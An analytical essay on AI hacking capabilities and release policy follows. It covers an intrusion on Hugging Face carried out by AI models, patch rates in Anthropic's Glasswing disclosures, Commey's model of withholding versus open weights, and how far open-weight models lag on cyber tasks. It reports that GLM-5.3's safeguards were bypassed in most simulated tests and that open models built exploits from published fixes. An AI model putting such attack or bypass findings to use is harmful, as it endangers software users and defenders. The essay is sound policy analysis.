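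The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Fortune (2026). The models took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. They got in through a malicious dataset, collected passwords and keys, and spread to several internal groups of servers over a weekend. The AI system that Hugging Face uses to sort security alerts spotted the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, but did not yet know whose models had attacked it.

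Hugging Face's security team needed to work out what the intruder had done. Reviewing more than 17,000 recorded events by hand would have taken days, so the team gave the work to leading commercial models. The models had to read the attacker's real commands and exploit code, but the providers' safeguards blocked this material. Hugging Face said the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker".

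*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models the team tried as Claude Opus and Fable. If that is correct, Anthropic's practice of redirecting risky requests from Fable to Opus did not help, because Opus blocked the material too.

The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own computers. They used it to help reconstruct the order of events, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The work took hours. Fortune (2026) noted that this part of Hugging Face's disclosure attracted more attention than the attack.

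Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials within the company, so Hugging Face might have had reason to use its own model even if the commercial ones had handled its requests. It advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but adds that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models.

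The safeguard classifiers delayed Hugging Face at a bad moment, but the company had the skill and hardware to finish the work without the safeguarded models. The same classifiers may stop other people from using captured exploit code in attacks. A classifier given only the text can't distinguish the two uses, but an AI company that had already verified Hugging Face's security team could have.

OpenAI's trusted-access programme had existed since February, and its permitted uses included malware analysis. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to it after the attack. Vetted access helps in an emergency only if the defender has already applied, passed the checks and turned it on, and many organisations won't think to apply until somebody has broken in.

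## Have defenders used their head start to repair software?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders first so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar model. This head start lasted about five months. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that comparable models "have now arrived". They meant GLM-5.3, a newer version of Z.ai's open-weight model, which can build complete exploits and, in their judgment, has no meaningful safeguards.

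During those months, some companies repaired a great many flaws in their own products. Open-source projects did much worse. By early September, Anthropic knew of repairs for only 421 of the flaws it had reported to them.

### From a suspected flaw to a protected computer

After a model finds a software flaw, people have to confirm that it is real and fix it before users are protected. For open-source software, Anthropic pays six outside security firms to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. Anthropic then sends the report privately to the project's maintainers, who are often volunteers. The maintainers write, test and release a patch, which everyone who runs the software then has to install.

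Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, the company includes a suggested patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project a large number of reports. After a patch comes out, it normally waits before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to update.

The last step, users installing the fix, is the hardest to measure. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers have released a fix, and doesn't know how many users have installed it. One of its best finds was in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked perfectly genuine. The maintainers have patched it, but there is no public figure for how many of those devices have the patch.

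Some fixes reach a project's main code but not a version people use, a problem the researcher Roi Nisimi discusses in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). This is dangerous because anyone can read open-source code, so a fix can show an attacker where the flaw was. *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (InfoQ, 2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can now turn such public clues into working exploits. A fix can therefore briefly increase the danger for people who are slow to update.

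### The first results, in May

Anthropic published its first figures on 22 May. Those for open-source software come from the company's own scan of more than 1,000 projects, not from its partners' work. Mythos Preview had listed 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202, and judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical.

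Maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, or about 14%. Anthropic had sent 175 of the 530 without an independent check because the maintainers wanted them at once, and it had another 827 confirmed flaws still to report. Counting flaws of every severity, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596, or about 6%, according to the dashboard figures preserved in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026).

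Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number. Most maintainers were still early in the 90 days its policy gave them. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic missed those repairs. The maintainers were also overloaded. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

In June, Schneier said that almost none of the flaws had been patched, called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details. Anthropic had good reason to withhold the details, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Its first explanation for the low number of patches was also reasonable at the time, since the programme was only six weeks old.

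That reason has not held up well. The 90 days had run out by the end of August for every flaw reported by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic knew of 629 patches. Even if all of these were for the 1,596 flaws it had reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them. This is a rough ceiling, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its counts and some of the unchecked reports were probably false alarms. Schneier was right to see the missing patches as a real problem, although they are better evidence that maintainers are overworked than that the data is bad.

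### The disclosure ledger

Anthropic publishes two records of its open-source work, a dashboard of totals and a ledger with one entry for each flaw that the company has reported or plans to report. Both cover all Claude models, so they don't show separately what Mythos Preview contributed.

Most of the outside scrutiny has come from VulnCheck, a company that sells security data and advertises its products alongside its criticism. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, VulnCheck researcher Garrity (2026) counted 26,153 findings in September, of which only 2,736 had reached the ledger. The ledger listed 202 as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421 patches. Garrity suspected that Anthropic had compiled the ledger partly with AI and had not checked it enough.

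The gap had widened by the latest update, dated 2 November, when the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and the dashboard listed 629. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two counts, points out that the dashboard includes every fix maintainers have released, even if they never answered Anthropic's report. The ledger's "fixed" label covers only some of these fixes.

The two records roughly agree on how many flaws Anthropic has reported. The ledger had 4,866 entries marked as reported and 217 marked as fixed, for a total of 5,083, while the dashboard showed 5,087. The other 412 flaws that the dashboard counts as patched are therefore probably in the ledger but still labelled "reported". This makes the dashboard's count of patched flaws the better estimate of repairs. But Anthropic's glossary defines "patched upstream" and not "fixed", and outsiders shouldn't have to use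 subtraction to work out how the two records fit together.

| Open-source flaws of all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) concluded from the ledger that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208, but even by that count, Anthropic was adding about 57 suspected flaws for every known fix.

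VulnCheck also noticed that duplicates in the ledger had risen from two to more than 1,600, and mistakenly took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Anthropic had been reporting some flaws twice, and when it stopped counting the duplicates, three of its totals fell between October and November. Reporting a flaw twice is still a fault in the programme, because an overloaded maintainer had to read both reports.

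Maintainers had already patched 18 of the flaws before Anthropic sent its report, which is better evidence that others find the same flaws. Anthropic says such rediscovery is becoming more common.

### Real flaws, but how serious?

According to Anthropic (2026), the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 94.2% of them. A confirmed finding may still give maintainers nothing worth repairing, since the dashboard also counts duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't intend to fix, for instance because an attacker could hardly ever reach the faulty code.

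Claude also rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. In September, Garrity compared their ratings for findings that both had rated. Claude had called 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had called 51.3% high or critical. The sample isn't random, because maintainers usually record a severity only when they publish an advisory, but a gap of 40 points is too large to ignore. Maintainers with little time can't decide what to fix first from a rating that nine in ten flaws receive.

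These problems affect maintainers more when nobody checks the findings first. In October Anthropic opened OSS Scanner, a free service that scans a project's code and sends the results directly to its maintainers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that the company had found more than 29,000 suspected flaws but had been able to review only about 6,000. Projects that join get their reports sooner but check the findings themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service to those that can keep up.

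Curl, the data-transfer program that Mythos Preview had scanned in the spring, is one of the better-run projects. It enrolled in late October and heard from the service on 5 November, according to *curl on OSS-Scanner* by Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer. Anthropic sent 45 reports in all, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 that curl had published, its maintainers had rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, about three-quarters of those they had judged. They had confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine.

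This shows how much work the firms were saving maintainers by reviewing findings first. Anthropic removed its own bottleneck partly by passing that work on to maintainers, who have less time for it. The result doesn't disprove the 94.2% figure, which applies to findings the firms reviewed, and curl was already unusually well checked.

### Companies repairing their own code

Anthropic's partners had a much easier task, because they could repair their own software without reporting the flaws to anybody. Mozilla is the best public example of a partner using the head start as Anthropic intended. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

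The public knows what most partners found, but not how much they have repaired. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic's update doesn't say how many of these Cloudflare had repaired, and there is no total for repairs to the more than ten thousand serious flaws that partners had found by May. There are indirect signs of progress, such as a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks with more than five times its usual number of patches. None of this appears in the ledger, so critics who judge the whole project by its few hundred open-source repairs underestimate it.

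Companies also patched many flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a model that anyone could buy. Customers of Claude Security, the code-scanning product, used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the product's first three weeks, while open-source maintainers patched 97 in the first weeks of Project Glasswing.

The two numbers don't show that Opus 4.7 is the better model. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes how customers scan their own code repositories, so the person who reads a finding can usually change the code the same day. A finding in open-source software must first be reviewed and then reported privately to a volunteer. Anthropic also gave no severities for the 2,100 flaws, so many may have been minor, and did not say how many customers took part.

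The comparison still shows how much repair depends on who owns the code, and Anthropic's own record fits this pattern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that number alongside the 629 open-source patches. The ratio means little, because an "issue" may be as small as a bad setting. But a company that controls its systems and pays its engineers can fix a long list of problems.

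Public models can therefore do much of defenders' repair work. Mythos Preview was probably more useful for difficult flaws and for writing exploits to prove that a flaw was real. Firms outside the programme could have started on the rest in April with the public models they already had, and Anthropic says many did.

### Has any of this prevented an attack?

Anthropic has described one case in which Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Someone had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to obtain the money. This was a real benefit of access, but preventing fraud is not evidence that defenders have used their head start to repair software.

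There is only indirect evidence about the repairs themselves. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited just two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and suggested that the flaws were of little use to attackers. Successful repairs could also explain the low number, since attackers can't use a flaw on patched machines. And attackers never exploit most published flaws, whoever finds them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare flaws of similar severity that maintainers repaired early and late, and nobody seems to have done this.

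The release of GLM-5.3 might have tested whether defenders had used their head start. On 6 October, more than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert noted that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). That is mildly reassuring, but it can't be credited to Project Glasswing, because thousands of the reported flaws were still unpatched at the time. Attackers also rarely announce which model they used, and victims may take months to notice a break-in.

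The claim that these repairs prevented attacks is an inference. Some of the repaired flaws were serious, including in wolfSSL. Other people are increasingly finding the same flaws that Claude does, so attackers would probably have found some of them too. It is unknown how many they would have used.

### More time, more recipients or more repair staff?

A longer head start would have helped open-source software only slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws for which it knew of no patch. Maintainers had released about 208 patches in the previous two months. At that rate, they would need more than three years to fix the rest, even if Anthropic sent them nothing new, and another two months of withholding would have allowed roughly 200 more repairs. The true backlog is smaller because the count includes false alarms and flaws not worth fixing, but no company could plausibly give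 defenders a three-year head start.

Giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview would have helped if they had their own code and people to repair it. A hospital software company, for example, has its own engineers to make repairs, so it doesn't take up volunteers' time. Another team scanning the same open-source projects would mostly have sent more reports to the same volunteers. Anthropic's expansion in June to about 150 more organisations made sense for this reason, although Anthropic has not published a count of their repairs.

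For open-source software, the main shortage was of people to check findings and fix flaws. Anthropic says human review is what limits how fast it can report flaws. Up to 4,147 findings that the firms had confirmed by November had still not gone to maintainers, though some were duplicates. But hiring more reviewers would only have moved the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers, who already had thousands of reports they hadn't acted on.

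Careful checking does seem to help maintainers use their time better. KIberblick's publisher runs its own small search for open-source flaws and reports each one only after a second check and a reproducible demonstration. It says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. Those findings came from 15 projects, an average of eight each, compared with about seven and a half for Anthropic's 5,087 reports. The number of reports per project therefore doesn't explain the difference in fix rates, at least on average. The quality of the reports may explain it, and so may the choice of projects. KIberblick is also not a neutral source on its publisher's work.

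An active team can also move quickly when it has to, though many projects have nobody who could do so. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the curl project brought a release forward by a few weeks after learning of one significant flaw, and planned to include fixes for 21 lesser ones.

Anthropic's main offer to open-source projects has been free use of its models. In August it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, partly for patching flaws in widely used projects. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) objected that "credits are not maintainers", because a project needs people to use the credits. Credits can still save a maintainer time if the model drafts a good patch. But someone who understands the project has to check that the patch doesn't break anything and take responsibility for it, so paying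 salaries would have helped more.

Maintainers will soon have less time to repair flaws before they are made public. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the company's wait before publishing a serious flaw from 90 days to 30, for flaws reported from January 2027. *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws, will also shorten its deadline, to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

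Anthropic's reasoning is sound but incomplete. If another model is likely to find the same flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for three months mostly protects attackers who already know about it. A deadline also pushes a company with engineers and other priorities to fix the flaw sooner. It does little for a volunteer who has no time or help, though Anthropic allows extensions for flaws that are hard to fix and exempts findings that no human has reviewed.

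Anthropic is giving maintainers another 30 days to deal with serious flaws already past the old deadline, and plans to start publishing the reports in January. Publication will be the first test of whether defenders have used their head start, because attackers will then also know about any unpatched flaws, whichever model they use.

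## Whom does withholding delay most?

Withholding a model delays some groups more than others. A well-funded criminal group may steal a copy, buy access through a reseller or run a comparable open-weight model, while a small hospital may have to wait until somebody sells it a finished product. In Commey's mathematical model, a restriction can delay ordinary defenders more than skilled attackers, depending on how fast each group finds a substitute. Nobody has measured how fast they do, so Commey's numbers are illustrative assumptions.

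### What release adds to each group

Commey considers skilled attackers, who look for substitutes; casual attackers, who use whatever is easy to get; and ordinary defenders, such as the maintainers of small software projects. A model counts as a substitute only for tasks it can do well enough. It may be good enough to find flaws but not to break into a network unaided.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
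|---|---|---|
| λS | Rate at which skilled attackers find a substitute | 0.95 a year |
| λD | Rate at which ordinary defenders find one | 0.70 a year |
| qS, qD | Usefulness of the withheld model to skilled attackers and to defenders | 1.10 and 0.95 |
| t | Time since the company decided to withhold the model | Any number of years |
| μ | Rate at which selected defenders put protection in place | 2.5 a year |
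| τ | Time for which only selected defenders have the model | Up to 2 years |

The average wait is one divided by the rate, which gives about 13 months for skilled attackers and 17 months for defenders. If a group has several independent routes to a substitute, such as theft, distillation and a rival's release, its total rate is the sum of the rates for each route.

A rate of 0.95 a year means that a group still without a substitute has about a 7.9% chance (0.95 ÷ 12) of finding one in the next month. Its chance of finding none in twelve months is 0.921 to the twelfth power, or 0.37. If the year is divided into ever shorter periods, this approaches e^(−0.95), or 0.39, where e is the constant 2.718. The chance of success within a year is therefore about 61%, not 95%.

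Multiplying this chance of still having no substitute by the model's usefulness gives what release adds for a group:

**Capability added by release = usefulness × e^(−rate × time)**

The table applies this formula one year after the decision, with the model equally useful to everyone (a usefulness of 1).

| Group | Chance of having a substitute anyway | Capability added by release |
|---|---|---|
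| Skilled attackers | 61% | 0.39 |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers with no other route | Almost none | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a withheld model helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers, because a larger share of the attackers would already have found a substitute. This is true whenever the model is released, provided that it is equally useful to both groups and that skilled attackers find substitutes faster.

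This doesn't always hold with Commey's own figures for usefulness, which make the AI model slightly more valuable to attackers. After six months, release would have added 0.68 for skilled attackers and 0.67 for defenders. After a year, the figures are 0.43 and 0.47. They are equal at about seven months, so anyone worried mainly about the first six months could use Commey's model to argue for withholding.

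The order can also reverse if defenders find substitutes faster. In one of Commey's examples, with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 0.82 for attackers and 0.22 for defenders. This is plausible because an honest security team can buy a rival company's model, while an attacker has to hide from that company's monitoring.

Release may do more harm than good even when it helps defenders more than skilled attackers, because it helps casual attackers most of all. Suppose that a unit of capability prevents as much harm in defenders' hands as it causes in skilled attackers' hands. With equal usefulness, defenders are ahead by 0.11 after a year (0.50 − 0.39). Casual attackers gain nearly 1, so release is harmful overall if a unit of capability does more than about a ninth as much damage in their hands as in skilled attackers' hands. This is the main weakness in any argument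 for release based only on skilled attackers.

### The chance that a head start works

A company can also give the model to selected defenders first and release it later. This protects people only if the defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the release. Commey derives the probability that they finish in time.

At any moment t, the selected defenders finish with probability density μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute is e^(−λS × t). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start until the release gives:

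**Chance of a useful head start = μ ÷ (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS) × τ))**

The fraction is the chance that defenders would beat attackers if they had unlimited time. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the release.

With a deployment rate of 2.5, a substitution rate of 0.95 and a window of half a year, the chance that defenders are ready first is about 60%. Attackers are ready first 23% of the time, and in the other 18% the company releases the model before either side is ready (the figures are rounded). If defenders are slow, with a rate of 0.5, and attackers are fast, with a rate of 4, defenders have only an 11% chance with a full year. Even an endless window would barely raise that, to one in nine.

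Faster repair is often more valuable than a longer wait. In the 60% example, doubling the window to a year raises the chance to 70%, but doubling the defenders' speed raises it to 80%.

The deployment rate of 2.5 looks too high for open-source software. Maintainers had repaired at most 39% of Project Glasswing's early reports by November, which implies a rate of about 1.1 a year or less. At that rate, the 60% falls to about 34%. Even this is generous, because a published repair protects nobody until users install it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 used about $1,000 of computing to build attacks on Firefox from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users.

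Z.ai tried this kind of release with GLM-5.3. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened its safety controls and gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that it then released the weights under a permissive licence. With Commey's illustrative rates, two weeks gives a typical defender about a 9% chance of finishing in time. Because the window is so short, the chance would be almost the same even if no attacker could find a substitute. For an even chance, defenders would have to put protection in place within about 20 days on average, which a browser maker might manage but most hospitals would not.

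Commey's formula treats all the selected defenders as one typical case. It leaves out faulty repairs and leaks of the model by partners, both of which would lower the chance. It also omits defenders outside the programme who find their own substitutes, so it may understate how much protection exists when the window closes.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey's full model compares four policies by their overall benefit to society, which is each policy's benefits minus the harm from misuse and a one-time loss for anything the company can't reverse. The table gives the results with the illustrative values, where a number closer to zero is better. The last two columns show the share of cases in which each policy came out best across 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of casual misuse and the speed of repair.

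| Policy | Result with illustrative values | Best policy, standard ranges | Best policy, wide ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access only | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions at once | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

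Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations Commey chose to try, many of which may be unrealistic, so this figure is not the probability that they are the right choice for a real model. The shares also depend on the ranges Commey used. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones.

The shares are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access was best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for casual misuse, but in 38.2% of those in the highest quarter. The speed at which skilled attackers find substitutes made less difference: controlled access was best in 25.3% of combinations in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest. So although the paper is mainly about skilled attackers' substitutes, its results suggest that a company should first find out how many casual attackers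 a release would create.

The policy ranking also depends heavily on the assumed benefits. Commey gives open weights with safeguards a benefit of 0.34 a year, for privacy, competition and local control among other things, but gives controlled access only 0.08. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, this difference of 0.26 is worth 0.74 in total (0.26 ÷ 0.35). Open weights with safeguards beat controlled access by only 0.35, so if these benefits were equal, controlled access would come out ahead by about 0.39. Open models do have these benefits, so the assumption isn't necessarily wrong, but the ranking depends more on it than on any difference in delay.

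The safeguards may also be weaker than Commey assumes. In the illustrative case, they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13%. But in simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The deterrence and bypass rates measure different things, since some casual users would give up at the first refusal. Still, anyone who looked up a simple technique would probably succeed.

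### What carries over to a public chatbot

Commey uses "open" to mean open weights. None of the four policies covers a public chatbot such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the shares in the table are not direct evidence on whether a company should open a hosted model to everyone.

The formula for added capability still applies to a hosted chatbot, because it depends only on what people can use and when, but the usefulness figures have to change. Commey assumes that skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from open weights and use the model in full, which they can't do with a hosted model. If a chatbot's classifiers stopped nine in ten attempts to use a dangerous ability, release would add about 0.04 instead of 0.39 for skilled attackers after a year, and about 0.1 instead of nearly 1 for casual attackers.

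The same classifiers also reduce what defenders gain from release. If they can't distinguish defenders from attackers and also block nine in ten of the defenders' requests, release adds only 0.05 for defenders. This is roughly what happens to requests for exploits on public models. Opening the chatbot gives everyone its other abilities, but almost everyone still has to wait for its ability to produce exploits.

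The irreversible loss is also much smaller for a hosted model, though the provider still can't take back exploits the model has already written or undo the training of rival models on its answers.

The formula for a head start applies to a single ability. With Gemini 4 Argon, for example, the Fairwind partners' head start in cyber abilities continues after the general release until attackers find a substitute or Google removes the public version's cyber safeguards.

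### How quickly do substitutes appear?

The best evidence on substitutes measures how long open-weight models take to match what closed models can do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated the lag for hacking at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The estimate is a range because the lag depends on the test. On 70 separate tasks, such as taking a program apart or exploiting a website, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated attacks that require many steps, GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it had only a few. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open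 models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

The open models were cheaper to run than the Claude models. At advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, so it is fairer to compare prices on tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both always solved. Those tasks cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices exclude the other expenses of an attack.

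In July, open models were still much worse than closed ones at building exploits, the ability that companies most want to restrict. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by UK AISI and the American government's AI testing centre, covers a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Given 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Kimi K3 failed to run its own code on the target for any of them. The best American models succeeded for 20 on average. Kimi K3 did take over AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, in one of ten attempts.

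Open models then improved quickly. GLM-5.3, released in August, could build complete exploits. Barry used its score on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests to estimate the lag in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to its approved users in June, so anyone could download a comparable model about five months later.

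Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42, according to Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*. Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Even if the reduction worked, the model could still break into simulated networks as well as Mythos 5 could.

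The best closed models have also improved. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run, although AISI had not deliberately planted a route into it. AISI concluded in December that the lag between open and closed models had stayed broadly the same, even as open models became much more capable. Attackers who rely on open weights therefore remain several months behind, but the abilities they get are increasingly dangerous.

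The lag isn't clearly getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task, so the lag was probably longer then.

Restriction may itself help keep attackers behind. The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 was so poor at exploits. A company that trains its model on a rival's answers can't copy answers that the rival's classifiers block. If this hypothesis is right, withholding an ability delays substitutes as well as denying people the original. Commey's comparison would then understate the value of withholding, because it takes the substitution rates under restriction as given.

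A lag of four to seven months would correspond to a substitution rate of 1.7 to 3 a year, well above Commey's 0.95. At those rates, release would add only 0.05 to 0.18 for skilled attackers after a year. This conversion is rough because, as Commey warns, a lag between release dates isn't the time a particular attacker needs. The attacker still has to run the model and use it successfully. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, although people can rent access from companies that host it.

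Open-weight releases also don't arrive at random. Commey's formula assumes that attackers are as likely to find a substitute in the first month as in the sixth, but if an open model takes at least four months to appear, defenders have four fairly safe months. Suppose the average wait is five months and defenders have a deployment rate of 2.5. Under Commey's formula, they have a 41% chance of finishing within four months and before attackers find a substitute. If no substitute could appear in that time, their chance would be 57%. A short head start may therefore be worth more than the formula suggests, at least against attackers who can't steal the model.

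A more serious problem is that an open-weight release reaches attackers and defenders on the same day. Commey treats the two groups' waiting times as independent and acknowledges that this leaves out shared events like these. If open weights are the main substitute for a withheld model, both groups get the substitute at about the same time, and the advantage goes to whichever group can use it sooner.

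Commey tested this separately by adding delays of up to nine months between the release of the weights and their effective use. Releasing open weights with safeguards at once did better than giving them to selected defenders first, but only when defenders could use the model sooner than skilled attackers could. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes opposing views on whether defenders can move that quickly. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which used GLM-5.2 in its own defence in July, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the AI safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

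Both are probably right, but about different defenders. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up an open model in the middle of an attack. Most hospitals don't have such engineers, and would be slow to benefit from a model even if they received it on the first day. For them, the most important delay is often the wait for a software supplier to fix its product.

### When harm can't be undone

The best argument for withholding a model, even for a short time, is that some harm is permanent. A company can release a withheld model next month, but it can't take back weights it has already published. AISI calls open-weight release of highly cyber-capable models a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Özcan and colleagues add that the lack of a catastrophe so far isn't evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

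An example with invented numbers shows how much a few months can matter. Suppose a new ability gives attackers a 2% chance a year of causing a disaster that kills a million people, and society needs a year to build a defence. If attackers have the ability from the start, the expected toll is 20,000 deaths. If withholding keeps it from them for six months and the defence is still ready on time, the expected toll falls to 10,000, even though the attackers eventually get the ability.

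Withholding a model helps only if it delays attackers more than it delays the defence. Suppose it delays attackers by six months, but the people building the defence also need the model, and being without it delays them by eight. Attackers would then have the ability for 14 months before the defence was ready, instead of 12, and more people would die. Excluding many other organisations may make no one less safe, as long as the people building the defence have access.

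Commey includes irreversible harm as a one-time loss, set at 0.38 for open weights with safeguards. If the loss were about 0.73, controlled access would do as well as immediate release, so someone who thinks the permanent damage would be twice as bad as Commey assumes should prefer controlled access. Giving selected defenders the model first would still do better than both, but partly because of the discount rate. Commey calculates that the best head start is 1.72 years, and at a discount rate of 35% a year, a loss delayed that long counts for 45% less. That is hard to defend for a catastrophe, which would kill just as many people if it came later.

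Commey's way of measuring harm also suits some dangers better than others. Apart from casual misuse, harm depends on the gap between what attackers and defenders can do. With the illustrative values, the gap is smaller when both groups have the model than when neither does, so giving it to everyone makes the world safer. That is plausible for software, because the model that finds a flaw can also help repair it, but much less plausible for a new pathogen, because a laboratory with the same model can't develop and distribute a vaccine as quickly as the disease spreads.

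Withholding the newest abilities can be worthwhile even if attackers already have older ones. GPT-6 Astra can break into a network that Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro probably could not, and even five months without such attacks would be valuable if defenders used the time. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, attributes a more pessimistic view to the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. On this view, trying to keep these abilities from attackers is already futile, and Lawfare agrees that organisations should prepare instead. This is largely right about skilled attackers and abilities that an open model already has, such as those of Mythos 5.

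The case for withholding is stronger in biology, where the worst harm is permanent and could spread far beyond the first victims. But AISI warns that its results apply only to hacking, and there seems to be no comparable public estimate of how far open models lag in dangerous biology. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. A company that withholds a biological ability may therefore gain five months or several years before open models catch up. With harm this severe, either delay could be worthwhile, provided that people who develop vaccines and screen DNA orders still get access.

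## Who decides who gets access, and who is left out?

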